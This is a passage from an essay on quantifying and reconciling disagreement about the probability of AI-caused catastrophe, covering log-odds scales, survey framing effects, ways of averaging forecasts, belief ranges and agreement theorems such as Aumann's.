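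Rosenberg and colleagues used this measure to compare questions that might bring the two groups together. They describe it as what Alice would gain in log score by switching to Bob's view if Bob is right, combined with what Bob would gain by switching to Alice's if Alice is right. In their example, Alice's probability is 60% and Bob's is 1%, so their disagreement is about 1.28.

| The two estimates | Squared gap in probability | Symmetric divergence (base ten) | Difference in AI's share of the $100 million |
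|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% and 20% | 0.0395 | 0.46 | $84.5 million |
| 40% and 60% | 0.0400 | 0.07 | $0.8 million |
| 0.01% and 1% | 0.0001 | 0.02 | $49 million |
| 99% and 99.99% | 0.0001 | 0.02 | $0.01 million |

Multiplying the two gaps makes sense because it gives the total loss across all the thresholds between two estimates. At each of these thresholds, the losses from the two possible mistakes add up to the gap in probability. If thresholds are equally common at every point on the log-odds scale, the gap in log-odds measures how many there are, and the total loss is the symmetric divergence. If they are instead equally common at every probability from 0% to 100%, the gap in probability measures how many there are, and the total is the squared gap.

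This connection between scores and thresholds is well established. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) derives the Brier score from evenly spaced thresholds and leaves the log score as an exercise. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) points out that the log score gives more weight to rare, high-stakes decisions.

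For AI risk, the log score's assumption that thresholds are spread evenly over log-odds seems closer to the truth. If they were spread evenly over probabilities, only one in a hundred would be below 1%, and half would be for measures worth taking only if catastrophe is more likely than not. But the log-odds assumption is odd too, because it gives thresholds between 0.001% and 0.01% about as much weight as those between 1% and 10%.

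In a similar debate in medicine, critics of the Brier score complained that it averages over thresholds no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues respond by averaging only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20% for a biopsy. Suppose the plausible range for AI policy is 0.1% to 10%, with thresholds spread evenly over log-odds. The median skeptic and the median concerned participant would then disagree about 96% of decisions, and two people at 0.01% and 1% would disagree about 49%. Two people at 40% and 60% would agree on every decision. The range is a guess, but people can debate it, and it may be easier to agree on than the risk itself.

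### Which scale answers which question

Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithmic measures partly because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Which change is more significant depends on what we want to know.

The first change takes more evidence to bring about, about 3 decibans compared with just under 1 for the second. It also matters more to the foundation with $100 million, which would move $7.6 million toward AI after the first change and only $1 million after the second. But for someone deciding how much to pay to prevent a catastrophe, the second change is 30 times as important, since it adds 240 million expected deaths and the first adds 8 million. For a single yes-or-no decision, a change matters only if it crosses the threshold for that decision. For someone who expects to face many decisions but doesn't know which, the second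 change is about nine times as large as the first, measured by the symmetric divergence.

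## How asking and averaging change the size of the gap

The skeptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% are each the median of eleven people's answers to a survey question. Changing the wording of the question or the way the answers are combined can move the result by more than the gap between the two groups.

### The same people, asked twice

For comparison with its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause by then. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the Institute's research director notes that both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

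The Institute then asked the same people again in a different format. It listed ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked for the risk of extinction as "1 in X". The median estimates fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for all causes.

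The drop from 2% to 1 in 30 million is only two percentage points, but in log-odds it is 58 decibans, two and a half times the distance between the skeptics and the concerned. These people had not learned anything new about AI in between.

The Forecasting Research Institute changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell from the experiment which one mattered. One reader of its announcement attributed the difference mostly to the format, because we usually see percentages in close elections and "1 in X" in lotteries. Another suspected the examples and suggested a good test. One group would see the rare events written as percentages, and another would answer in the form "1 in X" after seeing only common events, such as rolling a five.

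The examples clearly had some effect. When the Institute removed the rarest ones, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger told 80,000 Hours that these people might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low. People who call themselves optimists can also give high numbers. By Karger's account, a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic, but when the journalist asked if that meant zero, she answered, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%," which is not far below the concerned group's 20%.

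Even repeating a survey can change the median answer by several orders of magnitude. *The case for reducing existential risk* describes surveys of online workers by the researcher Spencer Greenberg. In the first, the median estimate of the chance of extinction within 50 years was 1 in 10 million. In the highest of three replications, the median was 1 in 100, although 39% of respondents still put the chance below 1 in 10,000. When some people give estimates in percentages and others in millionths, a small change in the mix of respondents can move the median from one group's range to the other's.

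Examples can also make estimates better. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million, but after hearing the figure for lightning, changed the guess to 1 in 70,000, which is closer to the right answer of about 1 in 50,000. Nobody can look up the right answer for AI, so we can't tell whether the public's second set of estimates was better than the first.

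As of the 2024 interview, the Institute had not tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. An Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on these groups because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous, since a drop of three orders of magnitude is much smaller than one of six.

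The wording of a question affects AI researchers' forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some researchers for the year by which an event would have a given chance, such as 50%, of having happened, and others for the chance that it would happen within a set number of years. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the answers differed for every event in the survey.

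In the 2023 study, both groups answered the same question in the same format. If the format multiplied everyone's odds by the same factor, the gap in decibans would not change, so the format could have created the gap only by affecting one group much more than the other. This may have happened to some extent, since most of the skeptics were superforecasters and probably had more practice with small numbers. But people who had spent eight weeks on the subject seem unlikely to go from 20% to a fraction of a percent because of a list of rare events. The skeptics' 0.12% seems less reliable, because many different numbers could express "very unlikely".

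### Rounding, floors and "fifty-fifty"

Some forecasting platforms accept only whole percentages, so the median skeptic, whose estimate is 0.12%, would have to enter 0% or 1%. Entering 1% would shrink the gap to the concerned group's 20% from 23 decibans to 14, and entering 0% would make it infinite, though the gap in percentage points would hardly change in either case.

*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews evidence that people tend to overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities near 0 or 1. Part of the reason is an "end-of-scale effect". If the correct probability is 0.1%, a guess can be too low by at most 0.1 percentage points but too high by many points, so random errors push the average up. This bias would inflate the skeptics' estimates more than the concerned group's, making the gap look smaller than it is.

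However, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, note that people give tiny probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them, and too little or none otherwise. They call this a "Heisenberg effect", after the physics of measurements that disturb what they measure. One of their remedies is to break a rare event into steps. Most people have little feel for a probability of 0.1%, but they may be able to judge three successive steps that each have a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, and these multiply to 0.1%.

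Worried forecasters may also have a motive to keep their estimates above 1%. Karger and colleagues imagine policymakers who ignore any risk below that level, which would tempt these forecasters to exaggerate. They advise against exaggerating because it would damage the forecasters' credibility, and would rather educate the policymakers.

People also often write 50% when they mean "I have no idea". Suppose ten people give 0.12% and an eleventh gives 50%. The median stays at 0.12%, but the average jumps to 4.7%, nearly forty times as high. So an average far above the median may reflect one person who thinks the risk is high, or one who doesn't know.

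Researchers can test some of these effects on rare events whose frequencies are known, such as deaths from lightning. Karger described an experiment with a few hundred people in which some ways of asking were already producing more accurate answers than others. This matters, Avital Morris explains in a post written with the Institute about its plans, because if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, some advocates of precaution would treat the lower figure as if it were the higher one. A reader of the post thought that people mostly err in the other direction, saying 0.001% when they mean something much smaller. The lightning tests can't fully settle this for AI, because extinction has no yearly record to check answers against.

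### How far apart the members of each group are

The medians also don't show the huge disagreements within each group. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Grilo, 2024) analyzes 163 answers on extinction from AI by 2100, converting them to risks per year. Converted back to risks by 2100, the nonzero answers have a 5th percentile of about 1 in a million and a 95th percentile of 37%. They range from 1 in 100 billion to about 92%.

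The distance from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 58 decibans, which happens to match the drop in the public survey. Seven people, six of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero. Grilo calls these answers unreasonable but supposes the forecasters meant that the risk was astronomically low.

The 2023 skeptics began with a similar spread. Rosenberg and colleagues report initial estimates from 0.0000001% (1 in a billion) to 3%, a range of 75 decibans. The final estimates ran from 0.0001% to 2%, or 43 decibans. The range narrowed by 32 decibans, which is more than the gap between the two groups' medians, but by only about one percentage point. Few people would call this the study's great success, because most of the narrowing in decibans came from the lowest estimate rising from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million.

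A published margin of error doesn't necessarily show how much people disagree. In the tournament, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for each group's median estimate of total extinction risk was only two to five times the lower end. Readers of the Institute's announcement explained that the interval for a median depends on how many answers lie close to the middle, and many answers fall there because people round to the same few numbers. The interval can therefore be narrow even if the rest of the group disagrees by a factor of a million.

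A median also doesn't reflect how high the high answers are. If six people say 0.12% and five say 30%, the median is 0.12%, just as it would be if all eleven said 0.12%. The average is 13.7%. Anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention would want to know about those five. Of the eleven actual skeptics, three finished at 1% or higher, including one at 2%. Those three answers alone bring the group's average to at least 0.36%, three times its median.

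### Splitting the difference

Suppose someone trusts the median skeptic and the median concerned participant equally and wants one number. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 10.1%:

(0.12% + 20%) / 2 = 10.06%

The other common method is the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the two odds together and takes the square root:

√(1/832 × 1/4) ≈ 1/58, or a probability of 1.7%

Averaging the log-odds gives 1.7%, while averaging the probabilities gives 10.1%, about six times as high. Each method moves both people equally on its own scale. At 1.7%, each has moved 11.6 decibans. At 10.1%, each has moved about 10 percentage points, but the skeptic has moved nearly 20 decibans and the concerned participant only 3.5.

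The methods also react very differently when the skeptic's estimate changes:

| The two estimates | Arithmetic mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 20% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.12% and 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.0001% and 20% | 10.0% | 0.05% |
| Exactly 0% and 20% | 10% | 0% |

Advocates of the geometric mean object that the arithmetic mean discards information. They argue that if a skeptic has good reasons for saying 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100, the combined estimate should fall by more than half a percentage point.

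They also point out that the geometric mean of odds is more consistent with Bayes' rule, because it gives the same result whether we average before or after updating on new evidence. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Suppose news arrives that both people consider ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The skeptic goes from 0.12% to 1.2% and the concerned participant from 20% to 71%, so their arithmetic mean becomes 36%. Averaging first and then updating the 10.1% gives 53%. The geometric mean gives 14.8% in either order.

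The geometric mean has done well in practice, too. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues tested several methods on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters, and the geometric mean beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. A check of about 850 resolved questions on the Metaculus forecasting platform gave the same ranking, with small differences. Most such questions have probabilities well away from 0 and 1, where the methods nearly agree, so these results are weak evidence about how to average 0.12% with 20%.

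*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen. Three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of the odds gives every event 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to only 97.5%. We could scale them up to total 100%, but then the answer for the first event would depend on whether we had also asked about the other two.

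The arithmetic mean is also right if one expert has the correct probability and we have no idea which. Someone who gives the skeptic and the concerned participant an even chance of being right should act on 10.1%, because expected losses are proportional to probability. On this view, the mean should barely change when the skeptic's estimate drops from 0.12% to 1 in a million, because the skeptic may be wrong, and then the exact number doesn't matter.

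One commenter objected to this with the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which makes a ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter replied with a case in which ten people give the same estimates for the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine consider only the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth says 1 in 10 after looking up the sequence and finding it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, so the outlier is the only person worth listening to.

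Skeptics will say AI risk is more like the lottery, since earlier predictions of doom have been wrong, and the concerned will say it is more like the virus, since they think they have seen something the others missed. This disagreement can't be settled by choosing an averaging formula. Without a good reason to discount either side, the arithmetic mean seems better for decisions about prevention, because it gives more weight to the possibility that the more worried person is right. The geometric mean is more useful for tracking how a group's opinion responds to evidence.

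How we average matters even more for a whole group than for our pair. In Grilo's data, excluding the zeros, the mean annual risk of extinction from AI is 0.12%, the median is 0.013%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.0055%. The highest is 22 times the lowest. But the 95th percentile estimate is 489,000 times the 5th, so whose estimate we use matters much more than how we average, as Grilo notes.

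### When the average should be more extreme than its parts

Satopää and colleagues got their best results by multiplying the average log-odds by a constant greater than one. In their model, each person's log-odds are what the whole group's information would justify, shrunk toward zero, plus some random error. Averaging removes much of the error, and multiplying undoes the shrinking. Forecasters call the multiplication extremizing because it pushes the result away from 50%.

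*Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* gives a general form of the adjustment:

t(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

If δ is 1, this raises the odds to the power γ. According to the paper, a straight average of probabilities is miscalibrated even when every forecaster is well calibrated. For example, suppose two experts both start at 50%, find independent evidence and end up at 25%. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against. Together, their evidence is 9 to 1 against, so the combined probability should be 10%, lower than either expert's.

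For AI risk, extremizing can give very different answers depending on γ. Satopää and colleagues found that the best values of γ lay between about 1.16 and 3.92. A γ of 1.16 turns our 1.7% into 0.9%, while a γ of 3.92 turns it into about 1 in 8 million. Even a γ of 2 gives 0.03%, well below the skeptic's original estimate.

But extremizing treats 50% as the neutral starting point. If the two experts had started at 10% and both risen to 25%, their combined evidence would justify 50%, and pushing the average down would be wrong. Combining 0.12% and 20% in the same way gives 0.03% if the starting point was 50%, 2.9% if it was 1%, and 75% if it was 0.01%. This calculation also assumes that the skeptic and the concerned participant have independent evidence, which they don't after eight weeks of sharing arguments. Nobody knows the proper starting point for a catastrophe that has never happened,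 so it is probably best not to extremize here.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Some people think it is a mistake to ask for a single probability. Lohn (2026) explains this with a six-sided die in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. We have seen three of the die's sides, one with a star and two blank. How likely is a star on the next roll?

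Suppose we have seen three of six sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three, the probability of a star is 1/3. But we know of only one star on all six sides, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. As many as four sides could have stars, because only two are definitely blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is our ignorance. Lohn argues that ignorance, rather than chance, is the main problem for AI risk.

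Lohn writes an opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

Two people can have the same Belief and very different probabilities. Lohn shows this with the study's initial medians of 0.1% and 25%, and it works just as well for the final ones:

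| | C | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median skeptic | 0.0005 | 0.4162 | 0.5833 | 58% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 0.0005 | 0.0020 | 0.9975 | 99.8% | 20% |

In this example, the two people see equally little evidence that a catastrophe will happen, but the skeptic sees a strong case that it won't and the concerned participant sees almost none. They would make more progress by discussing the reasons to expect safety than by repeating the arguments for doom.

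Nobody asked the participants for these three numbers, so the example shows only what is possible. Lohn doubts that the two groups had equal Belief, because the concerned participants gave positive reasons to expect a catastrophe, such as more intelligent species having driven less intelligent ones extinct. Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. Adding these two questions would take little effort, and the answers could show whether a low estimate comes from a case for safety or just from a lack of evidence for danger.

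Combining these opinions is harder. Lohn considers two experts who assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32% and its Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming. The 4.2% comes from multiplying the experts' odds, so it has the same weakness as extremizing.

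Ranges also leave open which number to act on. The expensive measure is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1%, and in the table above, both people's Belief is far below 1% while their Plausibility is far above it. A cautious government might act on Plausibility and a frugal one on Belief.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that governments shouldn't base policy on these estimates at all. They think a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, and that AI extinction has neither. They prefer policies that make sense whether the risk is large or tiny. *The Probability Conflation*, a reply to Tetlock by the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and colleagues, similarly argues that expert judgment fails to capture extreme risks and that forecasting tournaments don't fit the methods designed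 for such risks.

Tetlock's side answers that societies can't afford to protect themselves against every extreme risk, so they need probabilities to set priorities. Karger adds that people who debate AI policy already rely on unstated forecasts, and that explicit numbers at least give others something to disagree with.

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice works well for a measure cheap enough to be worthwhile even at a risk of 0.01%, because the case for it doesn't depend on whether the skeptics' 0.12% is off by a factor of five. But a more expensive measure may be worthwhile only at the higher estimates, and a government that rejects it has in effect decided that the risk is low, even if it refuses to give a number.

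Ranges also make convergence harder to recognize. If a skeptic widens their estimate from 0.01–1% to 0.01–30%, the new range includes the concerned group's 20%. But the skeptic may just be less sure, with no new reason to expect a catastrophe. Overlapping ranges are therefore weak evidence of agreement, especially when they overlap because they have widened.

Two people can also give the same probability but disagree about how much evidence is missing. On Lohn's scheme, a person with C = 0.1, N = 0.9 and I = 0 has a probability of 10%, and so does a person with C = 0.001, N = 0.009 and I = 0.99. The first thinks the evidence is complete, and the second thinks almost all of it is missing. New evidence worth 0.1 on this scale, all of it pointing to catastrophe, could raise the second person's probability from 10% to 92%, but the first person has no ignorance for it to replace. For ranges to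 converge and stay close, both sides would have to agree on the case for catastrophe, the case against it and how much is still unknown.

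## When disagreeing people should converge, and what counts as convergence

Several theorems describe when rational people must end up agreeing. All of them make strong assumptions, so the disagreement about AI risk doesn't refute the theorems, but we can ask which assumptions fail.

### Agreement through conversation

Aumann proved the best known of these theorems in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Suppose two people have the same prior, meaning they assign the same probabilities to everything before they see any evidence. They then learn different things and update by Bayes' rule. If their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know both probabilities, both know that they both know them, and so on without end.

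The proof is short. One person's information divides the situations that the common knowledge leaves open into cases that person can tell apart. That person's estimate is the same in every case, so it must equal the prior probability of the event across the whole set. The same reasoning applies to the other person, so the two estimates are equal.

A card game adapted from one of Aumann's examples shows why knowing each other's estimates isn't enough to make people agree. Someone draws one of four cards, and cards 1 and 4 win. Ann learns only whether the card is from the low pair (1 and 2) or the high pair (3 and 4). Ben learns only whether it is card 4. Suppose the card is 1. Ann puts the chance of a win at 1/2, and Ben, with three cards still possible, puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate, yet they still disagree. But Ben can't rule out card 3, and with card 3 Ann wouldn't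 know whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1, so Ben can't be sure that Ann knows his estimate.

Now Ben says "1/3". Ann learns nothing new about the card from this, so she repeats "1/2". If the card were 3, she would have learned from Ben's answer that it wasn't 4 and would have said "0". Her repeated answer therefore lets Ben infer that the card is 1 or 2, so he moves to 1/2 and they agree.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that if two people share a prior and can have only finitely many different pieces of information, taking turns announcing their estimates brings them to agreement in a finite number of steps. The two may seem deadlocked for most of that time, because for any number of steps there is a case in which both repeat the same conflicting estimates until the last step and then agree.

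*Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that almost any finite exchange of estimates could be the start of a rational conversation between people with the same prior. The only exception is an exchange in which one person claims complete certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. In one example, two people give an estimate of 25% four times in total, then both switch to 75%. So eight weeks of a skeptic repeating 0.12% and a concerned participant repeating 20% wouldn't alone prove that either was irrational.

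People can also agree without having learned all they could from each other. A forum review of the 1982 paper gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each roll a fair die in secret and estimate the chance that the results match. Both say 1/6 and never change their estimates, but if Alice said "I rolled a 6", Bob would know the answer. Such cases are rare for ideal reasoners, because with even slightly unfair dice the estimates would reveal the rolls. However, the reviewer points out that humans often can't work out the evidence behind someone's number, so they need to share their observations and analysis. A skeptic of AI risk who hears only "20%" learns very little about why the other person is worried.

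### Agreement within a margin

How long would such a conversation take? Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, counts two people as agreeing if their estimates are within a margin ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, calculated from their shared prior. No matter how much each of them knows, they need at most this many messages:

1 / (δε²)

As long as there is at least a δ chance that two people's estimates differ by more than ε, each message they exchange raises the average square of their estimates by more than δε². That average can't exceed 1 because the estimates are probabilities, so the process has to stop.

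Two people need at most 64 messages to have a 75% chance of agreeing within 25 percentage points. Aaronson says the world would be remarkably different if any two people could do this for sea level rise after an hour's conversation. The same margin is useless for AI risk, because estimates of 0.12% and 20% are already within 25 points of each other.

Reaching agreement within five percentage points, with a probability of 95%, takes at most 8,000 messages. But the median superforecaster and the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament would meet that standard without exchanging any messages, because their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, 0.38% and 3%, are only 2.6 points apart. Their odds still differ by a factor of eight, or 9 decibans. A margin small enough to distinguish their estimates, such as a tenth of a point, raises the limit to 20 million messages, which would take 38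 years at one message a minute. Aaronson, however, describes cases where a cleverer way of exchanging information needs only two messages.

The δ is also a problem for rare events. If two people are guaranteed to agree in only 95% of cases, the other 5% could be the cases where one of them has found evidence of a coming catastrophe.

A later restatement in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) can also count people as agreeing when their estimates are orders of magnitude apart. It defines agreement by a quarter of the average squared gap in probability. If two people were typically at 0.12% and 20%, this would come to 0.0099, so they would agree at a tolerance of 0.01. These guarantees all use plain probabilities, and that choice of scale affects who counts as approximately agreeing, though exact agreement means the same thing on every scale.

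### Watching the same events

Aumann's two people have the same prior but different information. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins had studied the reverse case in 1962, where people have different priors but the same information. As Miller and Sanchirico (1996) summarize the result, two people who watch the same sequence of events will come to agree about its future if they agree on which events are possible.

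QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* includes a simulation with a coin. A "skeptic" starts out expecting heads 11% of the time and an "optimist" 89% of the time. After 600 flips of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, their forecasts for the next flip are only about one percentage point apart. (Strictly, a different theorem covers a coin with one fixed bias, but the lesson is the same.)

We can't observe AI catastrophe repeatedly, as we can flip a coin 600 times. The theorem also gives no deadline for convergence. If nothing else brings opinions about extinction by 2100 together, they will converge only once the date has passed and everyone still alive knows it didn't happen, which is too late to be useful. If each person rules out everything the other expects, their disagreement can stay at its maximum forever.

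Shared data can also make people disagree more, as Jaynes noted, even when both sides trust the source. Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* gives an example in which two polling experts put a party's chance of winning an election at 42% and 58%. Both that party and its rival then choose their candidates. The first expert thinks the party has picked its weaker candidate and the second thinks it has picked its stronger one, so their estimates move to 33% and 67%, though neither has made a mistake. Nielsen and Stewart also show that if we slightly relax the assumption that both people agree on what is possible, a rational person must be certain that the two will end up either in consensus or polarized, but need not be certain which.

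Similarly, when an AI company releases a much more capable model with better safety tests, the release might reassure someone who mainly fears accidents but alarm someone who mainly fears competent, deceptive AI.

### Can rational people have different priors?

A related result, which Aaronson credits to the economist Robin Hanson, shows how far real arguments are from Aumann's ideal. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90% on average, rather than rising only to 10% or 15%. Likewise, a concerned participant who tells a skeptic "20%" should expect the skeptic to end up at 20% on average, though hardly anyone enters an argument expecting this.

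The obvious explanation is that people don't have the same prior. In that case Aumann's theorem doesn't apply, and two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree forever. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann conceded that his theorem might count as evidence against this, because people who respect each other do disagree. But he thought the evidence inconclusive, since people may respect each other's intelligence and still suspect each other of systematic biases.

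Aaronson expected to find that agreement takes too long. When he found otherwise, he concluded that the problem was the assumption of a common prior. He writes that Sunday school teaching partly creates five-year-olds' priors, rather than giving them evidence with which to update a shared prior over all religions.

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) describes two astronomers who have seen the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite or finite, and who attribute the disagreement to their different priors. Hanson asks what each would have believed before knowing which prior they were going to get, and calls these earlier beliefs a "pre-prior". He requires a person's prior to equal what their pre-prior becomes once they learn which priors everyone received.

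So neither astronomer can think the priors might just as easily have been swapped, whatever the size of the universe. Each must believe that their own prior would have been different only if the universe had been likely to be different, and that the other's prior tracks the truth only through its connection with their own. Such beliefs are hard to justify if, for example, you are more optimistic than your sister because of a gene you happened to inherit, since whether you inherited it didn't depend on whether optimism was correct.

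This seems to mean that an AI skeptic can't say "I'm just a more optimistic person than you" and go on treating 0.12% as the right answer. But superforecasters' habit of starting from how often things have happened before has a good record on short-term questions, so the skeptic can argue that there is some reason to think it leads to accurate forecasts. The concerned participant can answer that for a technology without precedent, the intuitions of people who work on it are a better guide. They would then be having the dispute about origins that Hanson says different priors require, and they could investigate part of it.

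Hanson's argument also has limits. Someone can reject the requirement linking priors to pre-priors. Aaronson, for example, sees a large gap between working out what you would believe with another person's prior and actually adopting that prior. Even someone who accepts the whole argument learns only that the two priors should be the same, not whether the shared prior should be the skeptic's, the concerned participant's or a different one.

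### Disagreeing with an equal

Philosophers ask, without assuming any particular prior, what you should do when you disagree with an epistemic peer. Kelly (2006) defines an epistemic peer as someone who is your equal in general intellectual virtues and in exposure to the relevant evidence and arguments.

Elga (2007) defends the "equal weight view" in *Reflection and Disagreement*: you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, takes this to mean moving to a probability halfway between the two. For our pair that is 10.1%. Averaging their log-odds instead gives 1.7%, which is just as consistent with giving both people equal weight.

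"Steadfast" views allow at least some people to keep their original confidence when others disagree. Kelly (2010) argues against the equal weight view, partly because it seems to throw away the original evidence. If one person has judged that evidence well and the other badly, it's odd that both should end up equally confident. Weatherson objects that philosophers disagree about the equal weight view itself, so those who hold it would have to become less confident in it. According to *More Hope for Conciliationism*, the idea that disagreement should significantly lower our confidence has met with a largely negative response since the early debate.

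After eight weeks, the skeptics and the concerned had similar exposure to the arguments, but whether they are peers is in dispute. Someone who thinks the superforecasters' record matters most has no reason to move halfway toward the other group's estimate.

I still think both sides should move somewhat, since it takes a lot of confidence to be sure that a whole group of capable people has misjudged the evidence. But if everyone moved to 10.1% out of respect, the gap would vanish on every scale without anyone having learned anything about AI. Outsiders might also mistake the 22 matching estimates for 22 independent judgments.

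### How far you can expect to move

A rational person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold tomorrow, each weighted by its probability. If they expected their estimate to be higher tomorrow on average, they would already have reason to raise it. This holds regardless of what they think of their opponents.

Suppose you put the risk at 0.1%, and let x be the chance that your estimate ever reaches 1%. Imagine freezing the estimate at the moment it first gets there. Those cases contribute x × 1% to the average, and the remaining cases can't contribute less than zero, so:

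0.1% ≥ x × 1%

x ≤ 10%

If your current estimate is 0.1%, the chance that it later rises to 1% can be at most 10%, and it can be that high only if your estimate falls to zero in every other case. If you give a 5% chance to reaching 1%, your estimate must average about 0.053% in the other cases.

More generally, the chance that an estimate ever rises from p to a higher value t is at most p/t. The chance that it ever falls from p to a lower value t is at most (1 − p)/(1 − t), by the same argument applied to the chance of no catastrophe.

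The median skeptic, at 0.12%, can assign at most a 0.6% chance to their estimate ever rising to 20%, while the median concerned participant, at 20%, can assign up to an 80% chance to theirs ever falling to 0.12%. The second limit is so much higher because the concerned participant already thinks there is an 80% chance of no catastrophe by 2100, in which case their estimate should be close to zero by the deadline.

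So we shouldn't read too much into a study where few skeptics move by a factor of ten. If eleven people are all at 0.12%, they should expect that, on average, no more than 1.3 of them will ever reach 1%, let alone within eight weeks. A stubborn person and a perfectly open-minded one could look the same in that time.

The rule holds for probabilities but not for log-odds. The person with a 5% chance of going from 0.1% to 1% would rise by 10 decibans if that happened. If all the other cases led to 0.053%, the person would fall by 2.8 decibans in those, making the average change a fall of about 2 decibans. Someone can therefore expect their log-odds to fall without being inconsistent, but it would be a mistake to expect their probability to fall.

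### What a large change of mind was worth in 2022

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes for changing its mind about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means roughly AI that could cheaply replace human labor. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the announcement, gave his own probabilities for three claims about AGI. An analysis that moved one of these probabilities to a stated threshold would win $500,000, and some larger moves would win $1.5 million.

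| Claim | Move | Prize | Percentage points | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control causes existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% to 7% | $500,000 | 8 | 3.7 |
| | 15% to 35% | $500,000 | 20 | 4.8 |
| | 15% to below 3% | $1.5 million | 12 | 7.6 |
| | 15% to above 75% | $1.5 million | 60 | 12.3 |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% to 10% | $500,000 | 10 | 3.5 |
| | 20% to 45% | $500,000 | 25 | 5.1 |
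| | 20% to below 3% | $1.5 million | 17 | 9.1 |
| | 20% to above 75% | $1.5 million | 55 | 10.8 |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% to 30% | $500,000 | 30 | 5.4 |

The $500,000 moves differ by a factor of almost four in percentage points but are much more alike in decibans, ranging from 3.5 to 5.4. Each roughly halves the probability or a little more than doubles it, so Beckstead may have been thinking in ratios. Even the largest move in the table covers only about half the distance between the median skeptic and the median concerned participant.

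The fund rewarded only large changes because these would have clearer consequences for its work and be easier to recognize. It expected better answers to affect how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

The limit on expected movement applies here too. Starting at 15%, Beckstead could consistently think there was at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 75%, and presumably a much smaller chance of getting there because of an essay written within three months.

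The fund also anticipated the complaint that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI safety might not admit they were wrong. A separate panel of superforecasters would review some entries and could recommend prizes for work the fund had passed over.

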